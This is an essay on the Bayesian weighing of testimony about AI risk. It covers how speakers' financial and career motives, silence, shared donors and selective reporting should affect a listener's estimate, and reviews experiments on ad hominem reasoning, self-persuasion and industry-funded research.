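Silence is informative when it comes from a speaker who would almost always say something. The campaigner stays silent with probability 0.1 if the model is dangerous and 0.4 if it is safe. His silence therefore divides the odds of danger by 4, which lowers the listener's estimate from 10% to about 3%. His warning would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A critic who says that safety organisations would warn about anything should be reassured when they do not warn about a model.

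The table gives the listener's estimate after a warning and after silence from four speakers, starting from 10% each time.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Campaigner who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Speaker who warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
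| Executive who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% | 5% |

The tester's silence is more reassuring than the campaigner's because the tester is usually silent about safe models. Silence also means little from someone who had no chance to examine the model, or whose contract forbids discussing it, since they would be silent whether or not the model was safe.

The executive in the last row speaks against his own interest if he warns about his company's model, because the warning will lose the company money. He would therefore warn only half the time if the model were dangerous, and almost never if it were safe. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 25, which makes it much stronger evidence than the tester's, even though he is less likely to give one. If he reassures the public whenever he does not warn it, his reassurance lowers the estimate to about 5%, compared with 1% for the tester's. His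 interest weakens his reassurance without making it worthless, just as the campaigner's interest weakens his warning.

A costly act, such as resigning from an AI laboratory and giving up shares in order to criticise it, resembles a statement against interest if the loss is real. An engineer who can expect a book contract and a better job at a safety organisation might resign over a safe model more often than 2% of the time. If she would resign over an unsafe model 50% of the time and over a safe one 20% of the time, her resignation would raise the listener's estimate that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 22%.

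Personal sacrifices are better evidence of what someone believes than of whether it is true. Suppose the engineer's resignation convinces everyone that she is sincere, but people with her temperament have a 0.9 probability of concluding that a model is dangerous when it is, and a 0.6 probability when it is not. Her sincere belief then has the same likelihood ratio as the campaigner's warning, so the listener's confidence should rise only to 14%. Similarly, a founder who puts all his savings into an AI company shows that he expects it to succeed, but not that it will.

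### Ten speakers with one motive

If ten campaigners independently decide to issue the same warning, the listener should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, for a total factor of about 58. This raises the estimate to about 86.5%.

But suppose the ten depend on one donor and warn only when the donor wants a warning. All ten warn with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe, and otherwise none do. Ten warnings are then no more informative than one, and the estimate should be about 14%. A listener who treated the warnings as independent would become very confident on very little evidence.

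Listeners can make the same mistake with optimists. If ten executives independently say that the model is safe, each with the probabilities in the table, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 7,500. If they all say so because the same investors expect them to, the chance falls only to 5%.

Most real groups fall between these extremes. Ten researchers who share a donor but run their own tests are partly independent. Their statements are dependent to the extent that one still helps you predict the others after you know whether the model is dangerous. If one researcher disagrees with the rest despite pressure from the donor, that statement deserves extra weight.

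Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people notice dependence between speakers. They told 100 participants that three economists, interviewed one after another, were completely certain that the UK stock market would crash within six months. Participants thought a crash unlikely at first and became more confident of one with each interview. When they then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and accepted the same theories, they became less confident of a crash and trusted the economists less, especially if the school had a bad reputation.

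A second experiment, with another 100 people, gave no information about the school's reputation. Participants who learned that the economists had attended the same school lowered their confidence, while those who learned that they had attended different schools did not. So people can allow for a shared background when someone points it out. In a public dispute, they may have to find it themselves, and they have more reason to look for it among their opponents.

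### Screening off

So far the listener has heard only that the speaker believes, or claims to believe, that the model is dangerous. If the speaker also gives reasons, the listener can judge them, and the motive may stop mattering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the high-risk view, explains why this happens in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences.

His example is a pavement that gets slippery when a sprinkler runs. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and when it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%. Learning that it is also night should not change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing about the sprinkler screens off the night.

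Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to experts. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see the arguments come to believe it. Bias can also affect what experts believe, which gives this graph:

*Truth → Argument → Belief ← Bias*

A listener who knows only about an expert's bias has learned nothing about the claim, because the bias does not affect whether the claim is true. Bias becomes relevant when the listener, like the campaigner, knows what the expert believes but not the argument for it, because bias is then another possible explanation of the belief. If the listener knows the argument and can judge it, neither the expert's belief nor the bias adds any evidence. In symbols, P(truth | argument, belief, bias) = P(truth | argument).

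Yudkowsky has an interest in persuading readers that arguments matter more than credentials, because many critics of his position on AI have better credentials than he does. But readers can follow the reasoning in the sprinkler example without trusting him, so his interest does not matter here.

He says that in practice nobody can ignore authority completely, because an experienced scientist is more likely to know of evidence against a claim and may judge a step in the argument by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. He would give a statement about probability slightly more weight if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. He adds that a good enough argument easily outweighs this, and mentions that he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

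### Private evidence, hard arguments and chosen results

The graph assumes that the listener can see the argument. When an engineer at an AI company says that unpublished tests of a model were alarming, outsiders have to trust her about what the tests found as well as what they mean. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence and one who passes evidence on. A doctor who receives a laboratory's test result has to consider whether the laboratory mixes up its samples, even if the test itself is good.

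Hahn and her co-authors showed that doubt about a source's reliability limits how far even very strong evidence should change a listener's mind. In their example, a source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and its reports are random if it is unreliable. If the listener starts at 50%, no report can raise their confidence above 80%. For the listener who starts at 10%, the limit is about 31%. Even if the engineer describes more alarming results, the listener's estimate should not exceed that limit. Letting an outsider repeat the tests could raise the limit.

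The engineer's reliability depends on more than her motives. Madsen and colleagues separate trustworthiness, the intention to give accurate information, from expertise, the ability to do so. A critic who relies instead on a disinterested person who has never seen the model avoids the engineer's motive but also loses most of her knowledge.

A published argument gives a listener who cannot follow it no reason to disregard the speaker's motive. Yudkowsky says that to such a listener the technical arguments are "just impressive noises". It can also be hard to tell whether one has followed an argument. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments about eight political topics. They could distinguish good arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about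 three times as much as its quality did. A sceptic who finds an argument for the high-risk view weak may mostly be reacting to the conclusion, and so may an advocate who finds it strong.

A listener who cannot judge the argument may still be able to judge the speaker by claims that are easier to check. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model a listener who tries to work out a source's expertise, its intentions and the truth all at once. In their model, the listener has to start with some knowledge in common with the source. For AI, this might be a forecast about next year's models or a description of a published experiment. Being right about those is some evidence of a speaker's competence and honesty, but weaker evidence that the speaker is right about extinction.

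Selective reporting is harder to detect, because everything the speaker says may be true. Suppose each test of a dangerous model gives an alarming result 50% of the time, and each test of a safe model does so 10% of the time. If a campaigner runs one test and it is alarming, that result is five times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it raises a listener's estimate of danger from 10% to 36%. Now suppose he runs twenty independent tests and publishes one alarming result if he gets any. He would almost certainly get one from a dangerous model, but he would also have an 88% chance of getting one from a safe model. The same published result should now raise the estimate to only 11%. If the other nineteen tests weren't alarming, a listener who saw all twenty results should conclude that the model is very unlikely to be dangerous.

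A company can also choose to report only its good results. If it runs one test and the model passes, the listener's estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 6%, but one pass chosen from twenty tests leaves the estimate at 10%, because even a dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least one of them.

In the graph, selective reporting adds an arrow from bias to the arguments the listener hears. Even if the published test was sound, the listener needs to know how many tests there were and who decided which to publish, so the speaker's motive becomes relevant again as a reason to ask.

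A speaker's omissions can also be evidence. Hahn and colleagues describe research on "damned by faint praise", in which a university referee writes only that a candidate is punctual and polite. Readers think less of the candidate, because a referee who knew of something better would have mentioned it. The effect depends on how much the referee could be expected to know. Similarly, if a company writes at length in a safety report about its model's politeness but doesn't mention whether the model can help to make weapons, readers have reason to worry, provided the company would normally have tested for this.

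### Whether people reason this way

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments on how people weigh a message's source together with its content. In the first, 97 sixth-form students read dialogues, such as one in which either the journal *Science* or a circular email reported that a drug had shown no side effects in one experiment or in fifty. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was larger when the source was *Science*. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, since the number of experiments matters more if the report is true.

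In the second, 120 university students read about an energy drink. Athletes' anecdotes changed their minds more when they came from a consumer watchdog than from a junk email. With statistics from scientific tests, the source made no significant difference. This looks like screening off, but the students could not check the statistics, and whoever sent the email might have invented them. The students may have treated evidence they had only heard about as evidence they had seen.

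Oaksford and Hahn directly tested attacks on the speaker. They had 32 students read dialogues in which one person had heard a third party's argument and another person attacked that third party. In one dialogue, a woman had recommended a building contractor, and the attacker pointed out that her father-in-law owned the company. Other dialogues used an insult or a charge of hypocrisy. In a control dialogue, the attack was a fair objection, because a researcher had claimed to be honest and the attacker said that she had twice tampered with her results.

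The students rated how strongly the first person should believe the claim before and after the attack. Their average rating fell from 50% to 37% overall, and from about 50% to 35% for the contractor. The attacks that textbooks count as fallacies did not differ overall from the control. A Bayesian model in which the attack lowered the source's reliability accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across conditions.

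That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four priors by hand to fit eight averages. They never asked the students what the first person should have believed before hearing from the third party, so the experiment cannot show directly whether an attack returns people to their prior or takes them below it. The best-fitting priors were all lower than the students' answers after the attack, which suggests the students did not overreact.

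Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) avoided the problem of adjustable numbers in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*. They studied arguments that something is bad because Hitler favoured it. The strength of such an argument depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour bad things than good ones. In two experiments, they calculated what participants should conclude from the participants' own stated probabilities, and in a third they supplied the frequencies. The participants' ratings of the argument matched the predictions well.

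According to one theory of argument, people have mental rules about which personal attacks are allowed, and they disregard attacks that break those rules. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) measured changes in belief and found that people responded to how relevant an attack was as evidence, which the theory could not explain. Their experiment was about everyday arguments, but they think it very unlikely that jurors could stop responding this way in court, where a judge may tell them to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character.

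These experiments suggest that people are fairly good at discounting a speaker when someone gives them a reason. Collins and colleagues found signs that people go further. The researchers asked 99 participants to rate how convincing various claims were, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants then learned who the speaker was, for example a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated the claim again. The average rating rose by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.7 points when the speaker was unreliable. The fall was 1.7 points when the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people online.

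Collins and colleagues think the fall shows that people take an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence that it is false. If so, many participants were wrong to end up less confident than if they had never seen the claim, because a drug addict is not obviously more likely to recommend valium for a cough if it doesn't work than if it does. But participants first saw the claim with no speaker attached. They may have assumed that it came from somebody sensible, and reasonably dropped that assumption when they learned otherwise.

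The same researchers also tested whether a claim changes people's trust in the speaker. Among 131 people, an expected claim raised the speaker's average reliability rating by about half a point, and an unexpected claim lowered it by 1.1 points. When they repeated the experiment, the rise appeared again, but the fall was too small to support a conclusion. In a final experiment, 416 people rated how convincing a neutral claim was, some after reading another claim by the same speaker. Those who had first read an unexpected claim rated the neutral one about 0.6 points out of 10 lower than those who had first read an expected one.

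Losing trust in someone who says something improbable can be rational, but it can also lead people with different starting views to disagree about whom to trust. Suppose two listeners hear a stranger warn that an AI model is dangerous. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger is always right, and a 50% chance that he gives such warnings half the time, whether or not there is danger. Before the warning, the first listener thought there was a 10% chance of danger, so her trust in the stranger should fall from 50% to 17%. The second thought there was a 90% chance, so his trust should rise to 64%. The first listener will then find it easier to believe that the stranger is only after money, although neither listener has learned anything about the stranger's finances.

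Her estimate of the danger should still rise, from 10% to 25%. After the first economist predicted a crash, participants in Madsen and colleagues' experiments likewise trusted him less and thought a crash more likely. If the first listener used her new distrust as a further reason to dismiss the warning, she would be counting its improbability twice, because the 25% already allows for the chance that the stranger is unreliable.

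## Explaining optimism about AI by equity, salary and career

Many people who think AI is safe enough to develop quickly earn their living by building it, selling it or investing in it. Their opponents often conclude that the money explains the opinion, and like to quote the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something "when his salary depends upon ...".

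### Yampolskiy's account of the sceptics

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, applies Sinclair's remark to AI. He argues that developers' careers, reputations, funding and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed, which makes it very hard for them to accept that their product may be unsafe and need outside review. He thinks any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest. He also says developers fear that one concession would lead to others, and eventually to a moratorium or a ban.

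In its strongest form, this explanation doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because an engineer may not notice that her salary affects which arguments she finds convincing. Self-worth may also be at stake, even for a professor who owns no shares. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that machines able to outperform people threaten their self-worth and so give them a reason to reject information about superintelligence even if it is true.

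But Yampolskiy also compares the AI industry to tobacco companies, which assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which dismissed concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". This is an insincerity claim, while Sinclair's remark is a distortion claim, because the man in it really fails to understand. The two claims need different evidence. A private memo in which an executive admits the danger would support the comparison with oil companies, but it would show that Sinclair's remark did not apply to that executive.

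Yampolskiy describes six types of sceptic, only one of which has a conflict of interest. The others are people from outside the field, AI researchers with no expertise in safety, professional sceptics such as the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, people who haven't read the literature, and people who have met only weak versions of the arguments. He classifies six of the sceptics' objections as biased and thirteen as technical. One of the technical objections is that people could always turn a dangerous system off, which is true or false regardless of who pays the person making it.

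He is less willing to explain warnings by motive. Some critics have said that Elon Musk warns about AI to win a technological race or to increase sales. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, reply that the first charge "ultimately falls flat" because Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that charge. Because the gift cost him money, it is some evidence that he was worried at the time. But a very rich man can be worried and still want an advantage over his competitors. If a donation were enough to clear Musk of self-interest, a chip maker could clear itself by paying for safety research.

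### Chip makers, investors and laboratory staff

Critics usually apply this explanation to investors, chip makers and the staff of AI laboratories, whose interests differ. An employee with shares in one laboratory gains if it beats the others, while a chip maker can sell to all of them and so gains whoever wins. Nvidia controls more than 90% of the market for the chips needed to build AI systems, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. It has also invested in many of the companies that buy its chips, according to WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, so it can profit from both its sales and its customers' success.

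Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a well-documented financial interest in AI policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling a chip it had designed for China. Huang travelled with the president, testified before Congress and argued his case in the Oval Office, and that July Nvidia announced that the administration was changing its position. Huang said that American chips should be the world's standard and that the United States was making a grave mistake by leaving the Chinese market to Chinese companies. Nvidia stood to gain, but an economist could still examine whether the export ban would have strengthened its Chinese rivals. The episode is also weak evidence of how dangerous Huang thinks AI is, because he could fear AI and still want to sell chips.

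Executives at companies that build AI have given reasons for setting aside the risk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's present problems deserve our full attention. He was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI's future abilities. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "immediate" and "tangible" risks when he criticised the agenda of the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

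It isn't obvious that Clegg's position served Meta. Critics have long blamed the company for misinformation and the loss of privacy, which people usually count among the present problems. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies talk about existential risk because it deflects attention from such harms. If he is right, Clegg would have helped his employer more by warning about extinction. Someone who suspects Clegg could answer that limits on training large models would cost Meta more than rules about misinformation. That may be true, but the suspicion depends on it, so the person making the accusation needs to show it first.

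### Debaters who argue themselves into a belief

The optimism of AI executives doesn't show that their jobs made them optimistic, because they chose those jobs and may have been optimistic already. Assigning people to roles at random avoids this problem. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where the rules assign each debater a side at random. The debaters learned the topic and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and filled in a survey just before the debate began.

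One debate's motion was that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The survey asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, did their country more harm than good. If true, this would have helped the side supporting the motion.

The researchers paid for accuracy, so that debaters had a reason to report what they really believed. A debater who reported a probability *r* had this chance of winning a cash prize:

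*chance of winning = 1 − (R − r)²*

Here *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who reported 70% would win with probability 0.91 if the statement was true and 0.51 if it was false. Under this rule, people maximise their chance of winning by reporting their real belief.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. Debaters were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where different people were arguing the same motion. When the researchers asked them to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, the difference between the two groups before the debate was not statistically significant.

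After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had widened to about 8. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference. More experienced debaters distorted the facts less but were just as overconfident about their side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation, since debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and then don't allow for this imbalance.

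A company's lobbyist or spokesperson does much the same work for years instead of minutes, so the effect on them could be larger. It could also be smaller, because people who debate in public learn what their opponents will say. A 7-point gap near 50% multiplies the odds by roughly 1.3. If arguing for a side had the same effect on people's estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe, two otherwise identical people would differ by about as much as 10% and 13%. Disagreements about AI are often far wider than that. The effect was equally strong on both sides, so it should also apply to someone a charity employs to argue that AI is dangerous.

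Schwardmann and colleagues also compare their results with laboratory experiments, where the effects were on average about five times as large. In one of these, by Chen and Gesche (2017), people advised others on an investment. Advisers who received a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, which suggests that they believed their own advice. The true effects may be smaller than the published ones, because journals prefer striking results. When other researchers repeated one of the experiments, on how people who argue one side of a lawsuit judge a fair settlement, they found an effect about half as large.

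### Voters who received shares

In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo tested whether owning shares changes people's politics. About six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly divided 1,345 Jewish voters into a control group and a much larger group that they offered financial assets worth $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indices, and participants could trade them every week. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys, so participants did not connect the questions with the assets.

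In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations. The assets reduced this share by 4 to 5 percentage points. They raised the share voting for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart negotiations, by 4 to 6 points from 25%. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

Sinclair might have predicted this effect, since peace talks tend to raise share prices. But it was at least as strong among people who no longer stood to gain because the researchers had cashed out their assets before election day. The $50 portfolios also had almost as large an effect as the $100 ones. Jha and Shayo conclude that owning assets made people pay attention to the economy and to what the conflict cost the whole country. Participants followed the financial news more and expected larger national benefits from a peace agreement.

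This makes it harder to say whether shares distort judgement. Someone who receives shares in an AI company may read about new medicines and productivity, and become more optimistic because she has learned something. She may also read less about the dangers, which would leave her with accurate but one-sided information. Owning shares could even make her more worried, just as the Israeli participants came to see greater economic risks in continuing the conflict. Participants had only $50 at stake, which gave them little self-interested reason to change their views, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a founder whose shares are worth a billion dollars.

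Schwardmann and colleagues cite another study, with larger stakes, by Di Tella and others (2007). Some squatters received legal title to their land by a process that was close to random, and those who did came to hold more favourable beliefs about markets. They may have been rationalising their good fortune or learning from experience what ownership is like.

### Who pays for the research

Medicine has the most extensive evidence on how money relates to published findings. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

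Studies sponsored by a medical product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often. Yet standard checks did not find worse methods in the sponsored studies, which were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment.

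*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 279 (92%) of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These percentages alone do not measure bias, because a company has good reason to fund a trial only when its drug already looks promising. This may also explain part of the difference Cochrane found between sponsored studies and others, since sponsors were not assigned at random. A company can also compare its drug with a weak competitor or leave a disappointing result unpublished, and standard checks may miss either practice.

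The closest comparison in AI is a company's report that its own model has passed a safety test. Readers should expect such reports to be somewhat too favourable, even when the test was competent. But the medical evidence is about what companies publish rather than what researchers believe, so it lends little support to Sinclair's remark. It is also of little use in judging a founder's opinion on extinction, which does not rest on trials that an independent group could repeat.

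### Bankers who bought houses

The American housing crash that began in 2007 helps show what people with a large stake in optimism believed. Banks had been securitising mortgages, or bundling them into products that investors could buy. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers had known the housing boom would end in disaster and had kept selling anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

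They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference and traced their property dealings in public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 financial analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

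The managers did neither. In each of those years they were less likely than the analysts to give up a house. In 2005 they made 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive replacement per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, the difference from the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not. Over the decade, the managers did worse on their property dealings than either group.

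Bonuses might explain some of the buying. The managers' average income at the time of purchase rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, while the analysts' rose by 16%. But the managers did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, which they would have done if they had expected their bonuses to end. They also sold many of the houses during the crash. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in some other way, although such bets were difficult and expensive.

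The result counts against the view that these managers were lying when they expressed optimism about housing, but it does not show why they were wrong. Their pay may have distorted their beliefs, people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, or the crash may have been very hard to foresee. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between reasons why the managers were unaware of the housing bubble.

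Some bankers did know that particular products were bad. Lawsuits uncovered emails in which people who worked on mortgage securities called them garbage. But someone can know that his product is poor without expecting the whole market to collapse. Likewise, an AI company's employee may privately think that a model needed more testing and still believe that AI will not cause a catastrophe. An email criticizing the model's testing would not show that her optimism about AI was insincere.

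A similar test could work for some claims about AI. If an executive says his chatbot is safe for children, it is relevant whether his own children use it. Buying a house worked as a test because the managers would lose money if they were wrong. A purchase that tests what someone believes about extinction is much harder to find.

### Why AI shares do not reveal disbelief in extinction

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) explains why people can put their savings into AI companies and still expect AI to kill everyone. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, their price rose 17% above the initial offer, although the company's founders had warned that the technology could end humanity. The investors will profit if the fears are overblown, and no other investment would be of any use to them if the fears are right.

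Suppose an investor has $1,000 and thinks there is a probability *p* that AI will cause human extinction before she can spend her returns. Money is worthless to her in that case, whatever she invested in. So for any investment:

*expected value = (1 − p) × value if humanity survives*

If humanity survives, she expects $1,000 of AI shares to grow to $3,000 and $1,000 of bonds to grow to $1,100. With *p* at 1%, the shares have an expected value of $2,970 and the bonds $1,089, and with *p* at 50%, $1,500 and $550. The shares are worth about 2.7 times as much as the bonds in both cases, so her estimate of the extinction risk doesn't affect which she should buy.

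People who think AI is high-risk may even have a reason to buy AI shares. Many of them expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they may also expect AI companies to become extremely valuable if humanity survives. A sceptic who thinks the technology is overrated would do better to buy something else.

Saving is more informative than the choice of shares. At a *p* of 50%, the investor's $1,000 of bonds has an expected value of only $550, so she has good reason to spend the money now. If somebody says that extinction is likely within five years but pays as much as possible into a pension, that is some evidence that they do not believe it. The evidence is weak, because people save from habit, and some save in case they are wrong.

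The argument applies only to disasters that make money useless. An accident that killed thousands of people and led governments to ban large AI models would cost surviving shareholders money, so buying AI shares suggests that the buyer does not expect such a ban soon. An investor who plans to sell within months may ignore a danger she expects in ten years. Some people who think AI is dangerous refuse to buy the shares because they don't want to help finance AI, so their refusal reflects their ethics more than their estimate of the risk.

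A shareholder in an AI company loses money if a government pause on AI development lowers the share price, whether or not the pause saves her life. She therefore has a motive to argue against a pause, but owning shares is not evidence that she thinks a pause is unnecessary.

### Brockman's private notes

Direct evidence of a person's motives is rare, but a lawsuit made some of Greg Brockman's private notes public. Brockman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. It started as a non-profit and later created a for-profit business. Musk, who had been a major donor, sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had misled him.

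In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's notes in her order sending the case to trial. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over the company's future, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, concluded from his notes and testimony that becoming a billionaire had been one of his motives.

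On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman then wrote in other entries that they could not say they were committed to this. If they were turning OpenAI into a "b-corp", a kind of profit-making company, three months later, "then it was a lie", he wrote, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. He also wrote that it would be wrong to steal the non-profit from Musk.

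These notes are better evidence than an outsider's guess, since Brockman wasn't writing to impress anyone. They show that he was thinking about a personal fortune when he considered how to organise the company, and that he doubted an assurance he and Altman had just given. Both are relevant to anyone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's promises.

But none of these entries is about whether AI is dangerous. To support Sinclair's explanation, an entry would have to show that Brockman's estimate of the danger fell as his expected wealth rose. To support the claim that he was insincere about risk, it would have to show that he privately feared a catastrophe he publicly dismissed. Someone who wants a billion dollars could think AI is very safe, or think it is so dangerous that careful people need a rich company to build it first.

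The notes also reached the public because they helped one side in a lawsuit. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of omitting important context and of using OpenAI's staff to help Tesla with self-driving cars. Elsewhere it said that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, with majority ownership, and that he started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Musk told the jury in April 2026 that he was suing because "it is not okay to steal a charity" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’*, 2026). His rival company gives him another possible motive, but it does not make Brockman's notes less authentic.

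### Sceptics without shares and worried shareholders

If money were the main cause of optimism about AI, people without a financial stake would rarely be sceptical of extinction risk. Several well-known sceptics have no obvious stake. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Her reason, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, is that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention to go to misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest in AI companies.

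People with and without a financial stake argue that focusing on extinction distracts from present harms. Clegg's salary cannot explain why Gebru finds this argument convincing. A critic could point to other interests, since researchers who study present harms compete with safety researchers for funding and attention. But that would be a different explanation, and it would apply equally to the safety researchers.

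Some scepticism is also older than the present AI boom. Yampolskiy quotes the report of a 2009 panel of experts whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked to consider AI's long-term future. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Nobody on the panel could have been protecting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which did not yet exist. But the panel's members had careers in AI and may have wanted the public to think well of their field, so their doubts are better evidence against an explanation by equity than against one by career.

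A greater difficulty for this explanation is that some people with large stakes in AI are worried about it. Musk owns an AI company and has warned about AI for years. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark founded Anthropic, and Clark describes himself as deeply afraid. If having a fortune in AI prevented people from understanding the danger, these men should be among the calmest. Critics often answer that they exaggerate the danger for profit, but then the same kind of stake is supposed to make one executive reassure the public and another frighten it, and the explanation gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

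A narrower version of Sinclair's explanation survives this objection. Owning shares may change what an executive thinks should be done about the danger without changing his estimate of it. He may accept a 10% chance of catastrophe but be too easily persuaded that his company should keep building because its competitors would be less careful. His salary depends much more directly on that conclusion than on his estimate of the risk. To test this version, a critic would have to examine his reasons for continuing, not his public statements about risk. This version might apply to Anthropic's founders as well as to the most optimistic investors.

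### Separating selection from distortion

If AI companies' employees turn out to be more optimistic than other people with similar knowledge, the reason may be that optimists are more likely to take those jobs. Similar selection may explain agreement among the staff of safety organisations. Some AI company employees who become alarmed will also leave, which makes the remaining staff more optimistic on average.

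Researchers cannot separate selection from distortion by surveying employees once. They would need to survey people before they join and again later, and compare them with similar people who never joined. Suppose a laboratory's applicants estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Those who go on to work there average 6%, and those who go elsewhere average 12%. Three years later, the first group's average has fallen to 4% and the second's is still 12%. Of the final 8-point gap, 6 points existed before anyone started work and are due to selection, and the other 2 appeared afterwards.

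Those 2 points might still reflect learning instead of distortion, because the employees have seen the systems from inside. To test this, researchers could compare employees who do the same work and have the same information but own different numbers of shares. If those with more shares become more optimistic than the others, money is a likelier cause than knowledge. Employees who choose shares over a higher salary may already have been more optimistic, so the best comparison would be between people who had no choice. When an AI company buys a smaller firm, for example, that firm's staff may receive shares they never asked for.

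If former employees become more worried after selling their shares, without having learned anything new, distortion is the better explanation for their earlier optimism. Researchers would have to follow everyone who leaves, since those who speak to journalists are not typical. Surveying employees anonymously would help detect insincerity, because an employee who reassures the public could admit her fears without risking her job.

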